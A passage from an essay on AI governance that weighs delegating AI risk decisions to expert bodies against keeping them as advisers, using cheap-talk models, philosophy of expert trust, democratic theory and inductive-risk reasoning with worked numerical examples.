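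With a bias of 0.3, the legislature can still gain from a more limited transfer of power. Suppose it forbids anything stricter than 0.7 and lets the expert choose freely below that. When θ is under 0.4, the expert adds 0.3 to it, as before. When θ is higher, the expert chooses 0.7, which is often closer to what the legislature wants than the expert's unrestricted choice would be. The average loss falls to 0.054, well below the loss from deciding without the expert. This resembles the arrangement in which legislators set thresholds and an authority applies them. A veto is less useful than a limit set in advance. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict is extreme.

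A legislature can sometimes get more out of expert advice if messages may go astray. Blume and colleagues show that a small chance of this can make both sides better off, because the expert can be franker when the legislature can't be sure what he or she meant to say. They credit the idea to Roger Myerson, whose example is a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. Noise can make advice informative even at a bias of 0.3. However, a parliament is unlikely to adopt such a method, and the gain can be small. In their example with a bias of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

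### Where advice does better

Dessein's result assumes that the legislature knows the expert's bias. With AI testers, legislators may not even know its direction, since some critics think the testers are alarmist and others think they are too close to the companies. This uncertainty makes delegation riskier, because the harm from bias grows faster than the bias itself. Suppose an expert is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.5. If the legislature knew that the bias was exactly 0.25, the average of the two, it should delegate. But delegating to this expert produces an average loss of 0.125, which is worse than guessing.

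Advice can hold up better under this uncertainty. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the person advised doesn't know whether the expert is biased upwards. An unbiased expert can reveal low values of θ precisely, but not high ones. By the same logic, a safety institute that some legislators suspect of alarmism would be most credible when it reported that a model was fairly harmless. Legislators could take that report more or less at face value and treat a warning as less precise.

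A legislature can also ask more than one expert. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several advisers and finds that it helps to consult people with small and opposite biases, although they still won't reveal everything. The bodies that advise on frontier AI offer little of this variety because they share several members. After hearing from AISI, a committee might learn more from a competent critic of AISI than from a second panel that shares its outlook.

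Legislators also have knowledge that testers lack. In the basic model, the expert knows everything relevant and the legislature knows nothing. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) points to later work in which advice can beat delegation because the expert sees only part of the problem or the person advised also has information. A tester may know that a model can find flaws in hospital software. A member of parliament may know that hospitals in her constituency have been waiting for that model to clear a backlog of scans. If she keeps the decision, she can combine the two facts, whereas an authority would have to learn about the backlog from somebody who might exaggerate it.

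Keeping the decision can also change what the experts choose to study. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, a paper in the *American Economic Review*, examines an expert who chooses what to investigate. An expert with the power to decide investigates whatever matters to them. If an adviser did the same, the decision maker would discount the advice, so the adviser may have reason to look for information that is useful to both of them. When this happens, advice outperforms delegation. For example, an AI institute whose staff care most about loss of control might, as an adviser, spend more time on fraud and cyber attacks because ministers ask about them. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the ministers are asking the right questions.

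People may also be more honest than the theory assumes. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory experiment in which a "manager" had to choose among three projects and only a "worker" knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite paid the reverse, and a compromise paid each 80. The manager could keep the decision and receive a message from the worker, or delegate the decision and exclude some of the projects or none.

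Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the managers' and distorted their messages when interests clashed. Their messages still conveyed more than the simpler versions of the theory predicted, and managers often kept the decision. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest number of credulous managers, who took messages at face value, gave even calculating workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful. The result is encouraging for advice, but credulity would be an odd thing to recommend to a legislature. Interests also clashed in only one situation, whereas an institute that is more cautious than the public may be more cautious about every AI model.

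### Values and reversibility

The model also assumes there is a right answer, θ, for the legislature as a whole. On AI, legislators who accept the same facts may still disagree about the answer. An expert then has a different bias relative to each of them, and handing the expert the decision settles their disagreement in favour of those whose views are closest to the expert's. A factual report is useful to all of them, however they vote.

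This is a good argument against letting experts decide how much risk to accept, but a weaker one against letting them apply a threshold the legislature has set. Applying a threshold still requires some judgement about values, because a tester has to decide how much evidence is enough, but the legislature can give instructions about that too.

A legislature may also find it hard to take a power back. Repealing the law that created an authority takes a majority and parliamentary time, and by then most of the people who understand the subject may work for the authority. Crawford and Sobel's model leaves this out because it covers a single decision. In the figures above, with a bias of 0.1, the loss per decision is about 0.021 lower under delegation than under advice. If the authority's bias later grew to 0.5, the loss per decision would be 0.25, which is 0.167 more than from guessing and enough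 to cancel the gain from eight decisions made at a bias of 0.1.

An expiry date would limit the damage, since the authority's powers would lapse unless the legislature renewed them. Advice, however, is too easy for a government to abandon. The American testing centre stopped publishing its reports without any vote in Congress. Some decisions about AI are also irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. A legislature that moves slowly to keep its options open may lose the most important one, such as the chance to prevent that release.

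### Reputation without power

Even good advice can stop having any effect. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) explains that in models of cheap talk, any equilibrium in which advice is informative exists alongside another in which the expert recommends at random without investigating, and the person advised ignores the recommendation. Neither can fix this alone, because the expert has no reason to do careful work for a minister who won't read it, and the minister has no reason to read careless work. Delegation avoids the problem by giving the expert the decision, and so a reason to get it right. An adviser needs some other way to persuade people that its work is worth reading.

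*Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs about its particular abilities and aims. These beliefs differ among audiences such as scientists, companies, politicians and patients. Carpenter distinguishes four kinds of reputation. An agency can be known for getting results (performance), for having decent aims and protecting the people it serves (moral), for expertise and sound methods (technical), and for following proper rules, whether or not people like the decision (procedural).

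The FDA's most famous success shows how much the power to block a product can help. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept refusing to clear the drug despite pressure from the company. Doctors then discovered that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Kelsey's refusal improved the FDA's reputation for performance, moral purpose and technical skill. An adviser with the same doubts could not have stopped the company from selling the drug.

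An adviser can build a technical reputation without any power, by publishing methods that other scientists can examine and repeat. AISI's test results give it a chance to do this, although outsiders can't repeat a test on a model they can't access. An adviser doesn't need power to build a procedural reputation either. The *International AI Safety Report* can show that it treats dissent as its rules require, and the EU panel can show that it votes properly.

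A moral reputation is harder to earn, because an adviser has fewer opportunities to give something up. It can still publish a finding that embarrasses the government that funds it, or announce that a feared danger has turned out to be small. Such an announcement may be the more persuasive of the two from a safety institute, for the reason Morgan and Stocken's model suggests.

Advisers have the most trouble building a record of good performance. If a government acts on a warning and nothing happens, people may conclude that the warning was mistaken. An adviser whose warning is ignored before a disaster was right but has prevented nothing. Regulators have a similar difficulty, but they can point to something they stopped. An advisory body could instead build a record of accurate predictions, such as which capabilities the next models would have. That would show that it understands the technology,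 but not that its advice makes people safer.

### How to make advice count

An adviser gains some credibility by publishing its advice. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which an expert can lie freely, with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which an expert can withhold information but can't lie about it. A private briefing to a minister is close to cheap talk, while a published evaluation with its methods and data is closer to verifiable disclosure because other researchers might catch a false figure. The adviser can still choose which tests to run and which results to report, and some evidence must stay secret because it belongs to a company or would help an attacker.

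A duty to respond constrains the government instead of the adviser. If ministers have to publish their reasons for rejecting advice, someone has to read the advice and be named as responsible for rejecting it. *Optimally Biased Expertise* notes that in a setting like the one above, any bias in the expert will make the person advised want to override a recommendation. If the bias is 0.1 and the expert recommends θ + 0.1, the government can work out θ and gain 0.01 by correcting the recommendation, and this temptation makes precise advice impossible.

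A duty to respond, which requires the government to explain any refusal in public, discourages it from correcting the expert's recommendation for bias. If the embarrassment or time involved outweighs the 0.01 that the correction is worth on the same scale, the government will follow the recommendation, so the expert has no reason to exaggerate. The average loss is then 0.010, as under delegation, instead of 0.031, but the government can still refuse in an exceptional case. With a bias of 0.3, the correction would be worth 0.09, and the government would be more willing to refuse and explain itself. The duty therefore protects an adviser more when its aims are close to the government's.

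This depends on refusal being difficult for ministers. If a minister can reply with two sentences about having "carefully considered" the advice, refusing is easy and the expert is back to saying "low" or "high". A deadline and a debate in parliament would make it harder. If refusing is too hard, however, ministers will follow bad advice to avoid trouble, and the adviser will have a regulator's power without a regulator's legal duties. Older advisory bodies have worked under similar arrangements, with mixed results.

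A government could also share a little power with its adviser. Alonso (2009) finds that giving an expert control over one activity improves the expert's advice on another if the two are complementary, meaning each is worth more when the other goes well. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes the advice worse. For example, Parliament might let AISI decide which models to test and when, while ministers decide what to do about the results. These two activities look complementary, because better testing makes a good decision about release more valuable. Nobody has tried this arrangement on AI, though.

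Expert advice is also more useful before a decision than after it, when it serves mainly to assign blame. In Sweden, senior judges on the Council on Legislation, or Lagrådet, give a public opinion on whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes on it. The council, which dates from 1909, can't stop a bill. But its opinion appears with the bill, so members of parliament know about any objection while they can still act on it, and the opposition can quote it in the debate.

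Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, use Lagrådet as a precedent for a new body on frontier AI. It would judge AI companies' answers to questions about control, not bills or the models themselves. The companies would have to say who inside the organisation can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer would need a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure. It would also have to show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop the system, or admit that nobody has. The body would publish its verdict on each answer, with its reasons and the company's reply.

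The advisory body would have five to seven members on fixed three-year terms. A levy on AI laboratories and investors would pay for it, with no contributor supplying more than 20 per cent of the funding. If no laboratory or investment fund took part within two years, the body would dissolve.

The comparison with Lagrådet is only partly convincing. Swedish judges compare a bill with a constitution and statutes that anyone can read, whereas much of the evidence about who controls an AI system is inside the company. Lagrådet also gives its opinion before parliament votes. The proposed body would give its first verdicts within eight weeks of a deadline and update them every six months, and a company could release a model between updates. A closer equivalent would be a technical council that gave parliament a public opinion on each AI bill, for example on whether a threshold based on computing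 power would catch the models the bill was meant to cover.

Rosenbacke and colleagues are also unclear about how much Lagrådet requires of a government. They write in one place that a government going ahead despite an objection "does so in the open", and in another that it "has to explain itself in the open". Publication alone would satisfy the first description, but the second is much closer to a duty to respond. They propose the stronger rule for the companies. Each important decision would have a written record, and the public summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. After a serious failure, reviewers would defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not a decision to ignore a warning without a written reason. Governments could adopt the same rule for warnings from their own advisers.

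Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they have an interest in its adoption. But they acknowledge that their historical examples are illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI, and they see publication as a first step towards contracts and eventually laws. They also accept that a warning has little force if its recipients know that no order will ever follow. This is a serious problem for a body that can only criticise companies, but less so for one that advises a legislature, which can pass a law if a company ignores the warning.

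## The case for trusting experts on signs a layperson can check

A duty to respond makes a government take its advisers seriously, but a legislator still has to decide which advisers to trust. She can't rerun their tests, but several philosophers have argued that she doesn't need to, because people who can't judge the evidence can often judge the experts. She can find out whether they work in the right field, whether they answer their critics and whether other experts agree with them. On this view, she should defer only to experts who pass these checks.

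### Relying on other people's reasons

The argument starts from the fact that people can check very little of what they believe. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. If beliefs were rational only when the believer had the evidence, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which seems absurd.

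Suppose an expert has good reasons to believe a claim. A layperson doesn't have those reasons, but has good reasons to think the expert does, for example because the expert has done the necessary research. Hardwig argues that the layperson's belief in the claim is then rational, even if he or she could never follow the research. But that belief adds no support to the claim. A chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If a minister trusts a committee that trusts a report based on a single test of an AI model, both the minister and the committee are relying on that test.

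Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on an illness and then overrules the doctor has replaced an informed judgement with a crude one. The patient also can't check the doctor very well. Asking the right questions may expose an obvious quack, but confirming a subtler suspicion would take a doctor's knowledge. It is sensible to ask other doctors, but the patient is then relying on more experts.

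This works best where there is a recognised profession to consult. Hardwig accepts that someone who can't find out who the experts are can't rationally defer to anyone. He also sets aside the problem of a patient whose doctors disagree, insisting only that the patient shouldn't make the diagnosis. Legislators dealing with AI risk often face both problems.

### What a layperson can check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers two experts who disagree. He objects to Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust as "blind". He argues that someone who does not have either expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than the other's, and he discusses five kinds of evidence for such a judgment.

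| Evidence | What a layperson can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether each expert answers the other's objections | A polished speaker can seem better informed |
| Agreement | How many other experts take the same side | They may be repeating one another |
| Credentials | Degrees, posts and other experts' opinions | They depend on the judgement of the experts who award them |
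| Interests | Who gains if people believe the expert | A whole field can share a bias |
| Track record | Whether earlier claims proved correct | Laypeople can seldom obtain one |

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, because anyone can check whether a predicted eclipse happens. Arguments are harder to use, since much of what experts tell each other means little to an outsider. But an outsider can still see whether each side answers the other's objections. If a tester answers every objection that an AI company raises, and the company never answers the tester's, Goldman would count that as a sign that the tester knows more. It isn't proof, since a quick, fluent answer may only show that a witness was well coached.

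Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turns similar ideas into a checklist for anyone with a high-school education and web access. A layperson should ask whether a scientist has the relevant expertise, is honest, and responds to evidence and criticism from other researchers. If so, the layperson should then ask whether such scientists agree.

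Anderson ranks expertise on a scale from laypeople to the leaders of a field. People's opinions carry much more weight once they regularly publish research in the field, and a doctorate in another subject counts for little. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Researchers fail the test of responsiveness if they refuse to share data without a good reason or avoid peer review.

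A layperson can also check whether somebody keeps repeating a claim after it has been refuted. Anderson imagines an opponent of evolution who says that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the opponent repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that this isn't an answer. However, if the opponent had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the answer would have passed this test.

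Anderson applies her checklist to climate change. A simple web search leads to a survey of research papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Many Americans nevertheless doubted that humans were causing warming. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values. She therefore claims only that laypeople can judge experts, and accepts that many don't.

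The checklist is harder to apply to AI. Melissa Lane has objected that credentials help when scientists face cranks, but not when experts from several disciplines claim the same subject. Whether AI could help somebody start an epidemic is a question for virologists and security specialists as well as computer scientists. Johnny Brennan worries about "epistemic trespassers", who have impressive credentials in one field but make pronouncements about another. Anderson's scale ranks trespassers below people in the relevant field, but for many AI risks nobody has settled which field is relevant.

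Anderson's test of peer review also fits AI badly, because the field moves fast and many researchers publish online before peer review. Open criticism can serve some of the same purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced early results from a panel that makes predictions about AI. Critics noticed that the report did not clearly distinguish predicting what the panel would say from predicting what would happen, and the institute revised both the report and the announcement. The mistake is a reason to read its surveys carefully, but the institute responded to criticism in the way Anderson asks for.

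### Counting heads

Advisory bodies often mention how many experts support them. It seems natural to trust a claim more when more experts accept it, but how much more depends on how those experts came to agree.

Suppose three experts say that a new AI model can carry out a certain cyber attack. Each is right 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Before hearing them, a legislator thinks the two answers equally likely. One expert's "yes" makes the odds 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, in favour of yes. If the three reached their views independently, each of them multiplies the odds by the same amount:

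(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

The odds are now 12.7 to 1, or a probability of about 93%. But if all three took their answer from a single source that is right 70% of the time, the odds are still 2.3 to 1, and the legislator has learned no more than she would from one of them.

Goldman gives the general rule. When experts X and Y both accept a hypothesis H, a layperson should multiply the odds on H by:

[P(X accepts H | H) / P(X accepts H | not H)] × [P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and not H)]

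The second bracket is Y's contribution. If Y believes whatever X believes, as a guru's follower might, the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistakes. For example, Y could have run a separate experiment, or looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning and found none.

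In practice, a legislator may not know whether experts relied on the same source. The table keeps the three experts from the example and varies the chance that all three did.

| Chance of a single shared source | Odds that three agreeing experts are right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| 10% | 7.0 to 1 | 87% |
| 25% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 50% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 100% | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |

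Three experts who are each wrong 30% of the time will all be wrong 2.7% of the time if they are independent, but 30% of the time if they rely on the same source. Even a 10% chance that they share a source nearly halves the odds that they are right when they agree. A large group can therefore deserve less weight than a small one. If five experts who rely on one source say yes and two independent experts say no, the odds are about 2.3 to 1 in favour of no.

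The bodies that advise on frontier AI are far from independent of each other. The EU's Scientific Panel, for instance, shares several members with the team behind the *International AI Safety Report*. Six members of the 2026 report's writing team, including the chapter leads Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, also co-wrote *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which 272 experts rated the dangers of AI. Six people can't have much effect on the average of 272 ratings. It probably matters more that experts on AI risk read the same research. Participants could also see each other's ratings and reasons before revising their own, which helps correct misunderstandings but makes the final ratings less independent.

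The bodies share data too. Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, so their report and the institute's surveys aren't entirely separate evidence about the future. Some of their evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber attacks comes from AI companies' security analyses. If three advisory bodies repeated such a finding to a legislator, all three might be relying on the same company's analysis.

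Experts who examine the same test results may still catch each other's errors, so their agreement has some value. But a legislator should ask each body whether it ran any tests itself or examined the original data. AISI tests models itself, so its agreement with a company's published results is stronger evidence than agreement from a panel that has only read them. Separate tests can't correct for a bias that affects a whole field, such as exaggerating the strength of evidence to attract funding. Goldman says outsiders will struggle to detect this kind of bias.

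### Believing experts and following them

The checks described so far help a layperson decide what to believe. Bennett (2022) argues in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* that they are less useful for deciding what to do. He distinguishes epistemic trust, believing something because an expert says it is true, from recommendation trust, believing one should do something because an expert says so. These correspond closely to deference in belief and deference in action.

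Bennett adapts a medical case to show how someone can believe an expert's factual claims and still reasonably reject the expert's recommendation. A 43-year-old woman has breast cancer that shows no sign of having spread. Her doctor explains the options and recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. The chemotherapy would make her ill for months, and she has recently divorced and gone back to work. She may accept everything the doctor says about the cancer but reject the recommendation because she suspects the doctor has underestimated how much her job matters to her.

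According to Bennett, a patient needs good reason to think that her doctor understands her values and has based the recommendation on them, though the doctor doesn't have to share those values. This is a further condition, and he finds that only some of Anderson's signs help with it. Signs that an expert is dishonest or ignores objections do help, because such an expert is a bad source of recommendations as well as facts. Credentials are much less informative, because a scientist can be an expert on a disease without knowing much about what patients care about.

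Agreement among experts can count against a recommendation. If people see experts as a separate class with its own interests, they may take a consensus as a sign that the experts want the same things. Bennett calls this "ivory-tower scepticism" and thinks it can be reasonable. Ethnic minorities in Britain and the United States were more reluctant to accept Covid-19 vaccines, which some attribute to their alienation from public health institutions.

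A legislator can likewise accept an AI institute's test scores but reject its advice to delay a model. She may weigh the benefits and harms of a delay differently. Even if she shares the institute's priorities, she might expect the delay to drive customers to a less careful developer, or worry that small firms in her constituency, unlike large companies, could not afford to wait.

Values can also affect experts' findings, because requiring stronger evidence before calling a model dangerous produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Bennett accepts that believing experts may therefore require some agreement about values, though less than following their recommendations does. AISI and Bengio and colleagues ask for less trust than they would if they recommended policies. A legislator who weighs false alarms against missed dangers as they do can accept their findings without wondering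 whether they understand her constituents.

### How far AI experts agree

Anderson advises laypeople to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts and to suspend judgement until there is one. Plenty of evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that experts disagree about the future of AI.

Experts' forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported its panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrived by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

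The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, takes a much faster course seriously. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research within a few years. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that its timelines had shortened slightly.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point long before AI outperformed most lawyers and accountants, so someone could expect an Automated Coder around 2030 and AGI around 2050 without contradiction. The two groups could still disagree about how quickly automated coding would lead to AGI. They also share some evidence. The AI Futures Project's model uses METR's measurements of the length of coding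 tasks that AI can complete, and the institute asked its panel to forecast METR's measure. If METR's tasks were unrepresentative, both sets of forecasts could be less accurate.

Bengio and colleagues think that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, but from their agreement on so wide a range, a legislator learns mainly that she shouldn't plan for only one future.

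Ratings of catastrophic risk look more alarming, and more precise, than forecasts of AGI. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about 24 kinds of risk over the five years from late 2025. With no new safety measures, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. With practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

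A catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. These are very different events, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different ones in mind. The ratings therefore don't contradict an earlier forecasting tournament, also cited in the study, whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

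The 24 figures can't simply be combined either. If the risks were unrelated and each had a 5% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 71%. But the categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, could belong to two of them. The 95% interval around the highest rating, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average and doesn't show how much individual experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues describe the ratings as a summary of expert belief, not measured frequencies. Anderson would also ask whether the panel was representative, since people already worried about AI may be more willing to spend three rounds rating its risks.

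### Warnings without a consensus

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, agrees with Anderson that laypeople should suspend judgement when experts in the same field disagree about the facts. The experts' opinions cancel out for the time being, and laypeople can't break the tie by turning to a group of non-experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, doubting that laypeople who try to identify the more reliable of two rival experts will regularly end up with a better-justified opinion.

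Watson treats disagreements about aims differently from disagreements about facts. In 2021 a British vaccine committee and the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disagreed about facts: the committee advised against Covid-19 vaccination for children aged 12 to 15 because it was uncertain about safety, while the CDC recommended it. The British government then authorised the vaccine because it was answering a different question from the committee, one that included disruption to schools and children's mental health. A citizen could accept the committee's medical judgement and still support the government.

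Expert disagreement about when AGI will arrive is largely factual, so a legislator has good reason to suspend judgement about the date. Suspending judgement doesn't justify assuming that AGI is far away. She can still accept claims on which experts agree more closely, such as that AI models have improved at coding, without judging where the improvement will lead.

But she still has to vote. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Whether a warning justifies action depends on what the action would cost as well as how likely the harm is. If a measure costs C and has a probability e of preventing a harm of size L, it is worth taking when the probability of the harm is greater than:

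C / (e × L)

For example, a testing programme that costs $2 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing a $100 billion loss is worth having if the probability of that loss is above 4%. Experts who put the probability at 5% and 20% disagree by a factor of four, but both should support the programme. If it cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 10% and their disagreement would matter. A legislator can therefore decide on a precaution without a consensus on the size of the risk, as long as the credible estimates are on the same side of the threshold or the legislator is willing to weigh them against each other.

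Whether the experts are independent can determine whether the $2 billion programme is justified. Suppose the legislator initially puts the probability of the loss at 1%, and three experts who are each right 70% of the time warn that it will happen. If they are independent, she should raise her estimate to about 11%, which is enough to justify the programme. If they are repeating one source, she should raise it only to 2.3%, which is too low to justify it.

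This reasoning is open to abuse, because anyone can justify a burdensome measure by imagining a large enough disaster. The checks on experts offer some protection, since a warning from someone who ignores criticism or lacks relevant expertise should barely change the estimate. Caution can also do harm, for example when a delay keeps a useful medical tool from patients, and those losses belong in C. The calculation favours measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A ban on the same models would have needed much stronger evidence, and more confidence that the people who recommended it understood what everyone else would lose.

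## The case against deferring to experts on AI risk

A legislator can use the checks in the previous section to judge whether an expert is competent and honest. Critics of deference think that even if the expert is both, the legislator could be wrong to defer, because the decision belongs to the voters or because the expert's values have slipped into the factual advice. Others object to the choice of experts, arguing that governments seeking advice on AI listen too much to people who build it and too little to people who know what it does in hospitals, schools and workplaces.

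### Self-government

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, believes that people govern themselves only if they can regard the laws they obey as their own. She argues that they can't do that if they leave political decisions to others and accept whatever those others decide, which she calls blind deference. *A militant defence of democracy* (Lafont 2020), her reply to critics of her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, distinguishes three kinds of blind deference.

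Deference is informationally blind when the person deferring knows nothing about the subject, reflectively blind when she has no reason to defer to this particular adviser, and politically blind when she has no reason to expect the adviser's decisions to match those she would make with the relevant information and time to think. Lafont's book criticizes only politically blind deference. By that standard, a voter who has never heard of a jailbreak can let an institute set the rules on testing if she has reason to believe it shares her priorities. A computer scientist who knows all about jailbreaks would still be deferring blindly if she didn't know the institute's priorities.

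Credentials, track records and agreement among experts give a voter reason to think that an institute gets its facts right, so she isn't deferring blindly if she relies on them. But she can learn little from them about the institute's priorities. Bennett similarly found that a patient can learn little from a doctor's credentials about whether the doctor understands the patient's values.

One answer is that voters should welcome a correct decision from any source, because it is good for everybody. Lafont replies with the example of gene editing in human embryos. A citizen who accepts a verdict in favour of editing only because the verdict is probably right doesn't know whether editing is harmless, or dangerous but worth the risk. Each reason would commit her to different views on other questions, such as how much risk some people may bear for others' benefit, and she can't adjust those views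 until she knows which reason applies. "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own," Lafont writes. A citizen who learned only that an AI authority had blocked a model would be in the same position.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit reaches a related conclusion from an idea about freedom. He holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if that person is kind and never interferes. People can be free under a government only if they can contest how it uses its power. By this standard, an AI authority that always decided wisely would still be objectionable if nobody could challenge it. Lafont also thinks self-government requires an effective legal right to contest laws. She doesn't think people can rely on their fellow citizens' duty to listen, and she thinks they need some evidence of past successes to believe that a challenge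 isn't a farce.

Such a right would be hard to guarantee to everyone affected by decisions about frontier AI. A company that lost a licence could afford lawyers, but a patient waiting for a medical tool might not be able to. A voter might never learn of a decision she would want to challenge, as with the EU panel's alerts.

These arguments are much stronger against a regulator than against an adviser. Lafont makes a similar point about "minipublics", groups of citizens chosen by lot to discuss a policy. Their members are accountable to nobody. She thinks this is not a big problem while they only advise, but would be dangerous if they had power. By the same reasoning, these arguments would be weak against AISI. However, advisers can also gain influence by deciding what politicians talk about. René Gabriels, in *The expertocratic shortcut*, criticises scientific experts who expect politicians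 to defer to them blindly and accept the agenda they set. An institute can set the agenda without recommending anything. If it publishes figures on cyber attacks every few months and none on AI in hiring, ministers are likely to spend more time on cyber attacks.

The best reply comes from the American philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues that citizens should choose society's aims and leave politicians, officials and experts to work out the means. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998), which draws on his work, describes the ideal as an equal say for each citizen in society's overall aims. Christiano (2015) returned to this "political division of labor" in *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State* to answer his critics. A taxi passenger who chooses the destination doesn't lose control of the journey by letting the driver choose the route. Similarly,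 a parliament could decide that no public AI model should help a novice make a pathogen, and let testers decide how to check whether a model does.

The public does sometimes care how an aim is met, though. A developer could meet parliament's aim by removing much of a model's knowledge of biology, which would make it less useful to students and doctors. It could check the identity of every user, which would reduce privacy somewhat, or it could delay the release. An expert who picks one of these options is also choosing who bears the burden. Parliament therefore has to say what it is unwilling to give up as well as what it wants to achieve.

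Christiano and Lafont disagree about the theory of self-government. In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* (2020), Christiano argued that Lafont's account has a central difficulty. She replied in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020) that avoiding blind deference is only a minimal condition for self-government. In practice they would probably accept much the same expert authority on AI. Lafont allows experts to make even important decisions, such as setting interest rates, if citizens have first settled the goals and priorities. She says that during the Covid-19 pandemic doctors and economists could describe the choices a country faced, but only its citizens could decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives.

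Christiano's defence of deference to experts assumes that citizens have already settled the aims experts should pursue. Yet he observes that people often seem to base political decisions on slim grounds, and few voters have ever had to say how much risk from AI they would accept. His defence therefore works well for a body with a specific mandate, but poorly for one whose vague mandate leaves it to choose the aims itself.

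### Values inside the estimate

The division of labour also assumes that experts can report facts without making value judgements. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they can't. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000, emphasising science that guides public decisions.

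Suppose two experts have tested a new AI model and agree that there is a 2% chance it will cause serious harm if the company releases it now. Holding it back for six months would remove the danger. They could make two mistakes, releasing a harmful model or delaying a harmless one. If p is the probability of harm, H is how bad the first mistake would be and D is how bad the second would be, they should hold the model back when:

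p × H > (1 − p) × D

In other words, p must be greater than D / (D + H). The first expert thinks serious harm would be 20 times as bad as a needless delay, and the second thinks it would be 100 times as bad.

| Serious harm compared with a needless delay | Hold the model back if the risk is above | Decision at a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times as bad | 4.8% | Release |
| 49 times as bad | 2.0% | Either |
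| 100 times as bad | 1.0% | Hold back |

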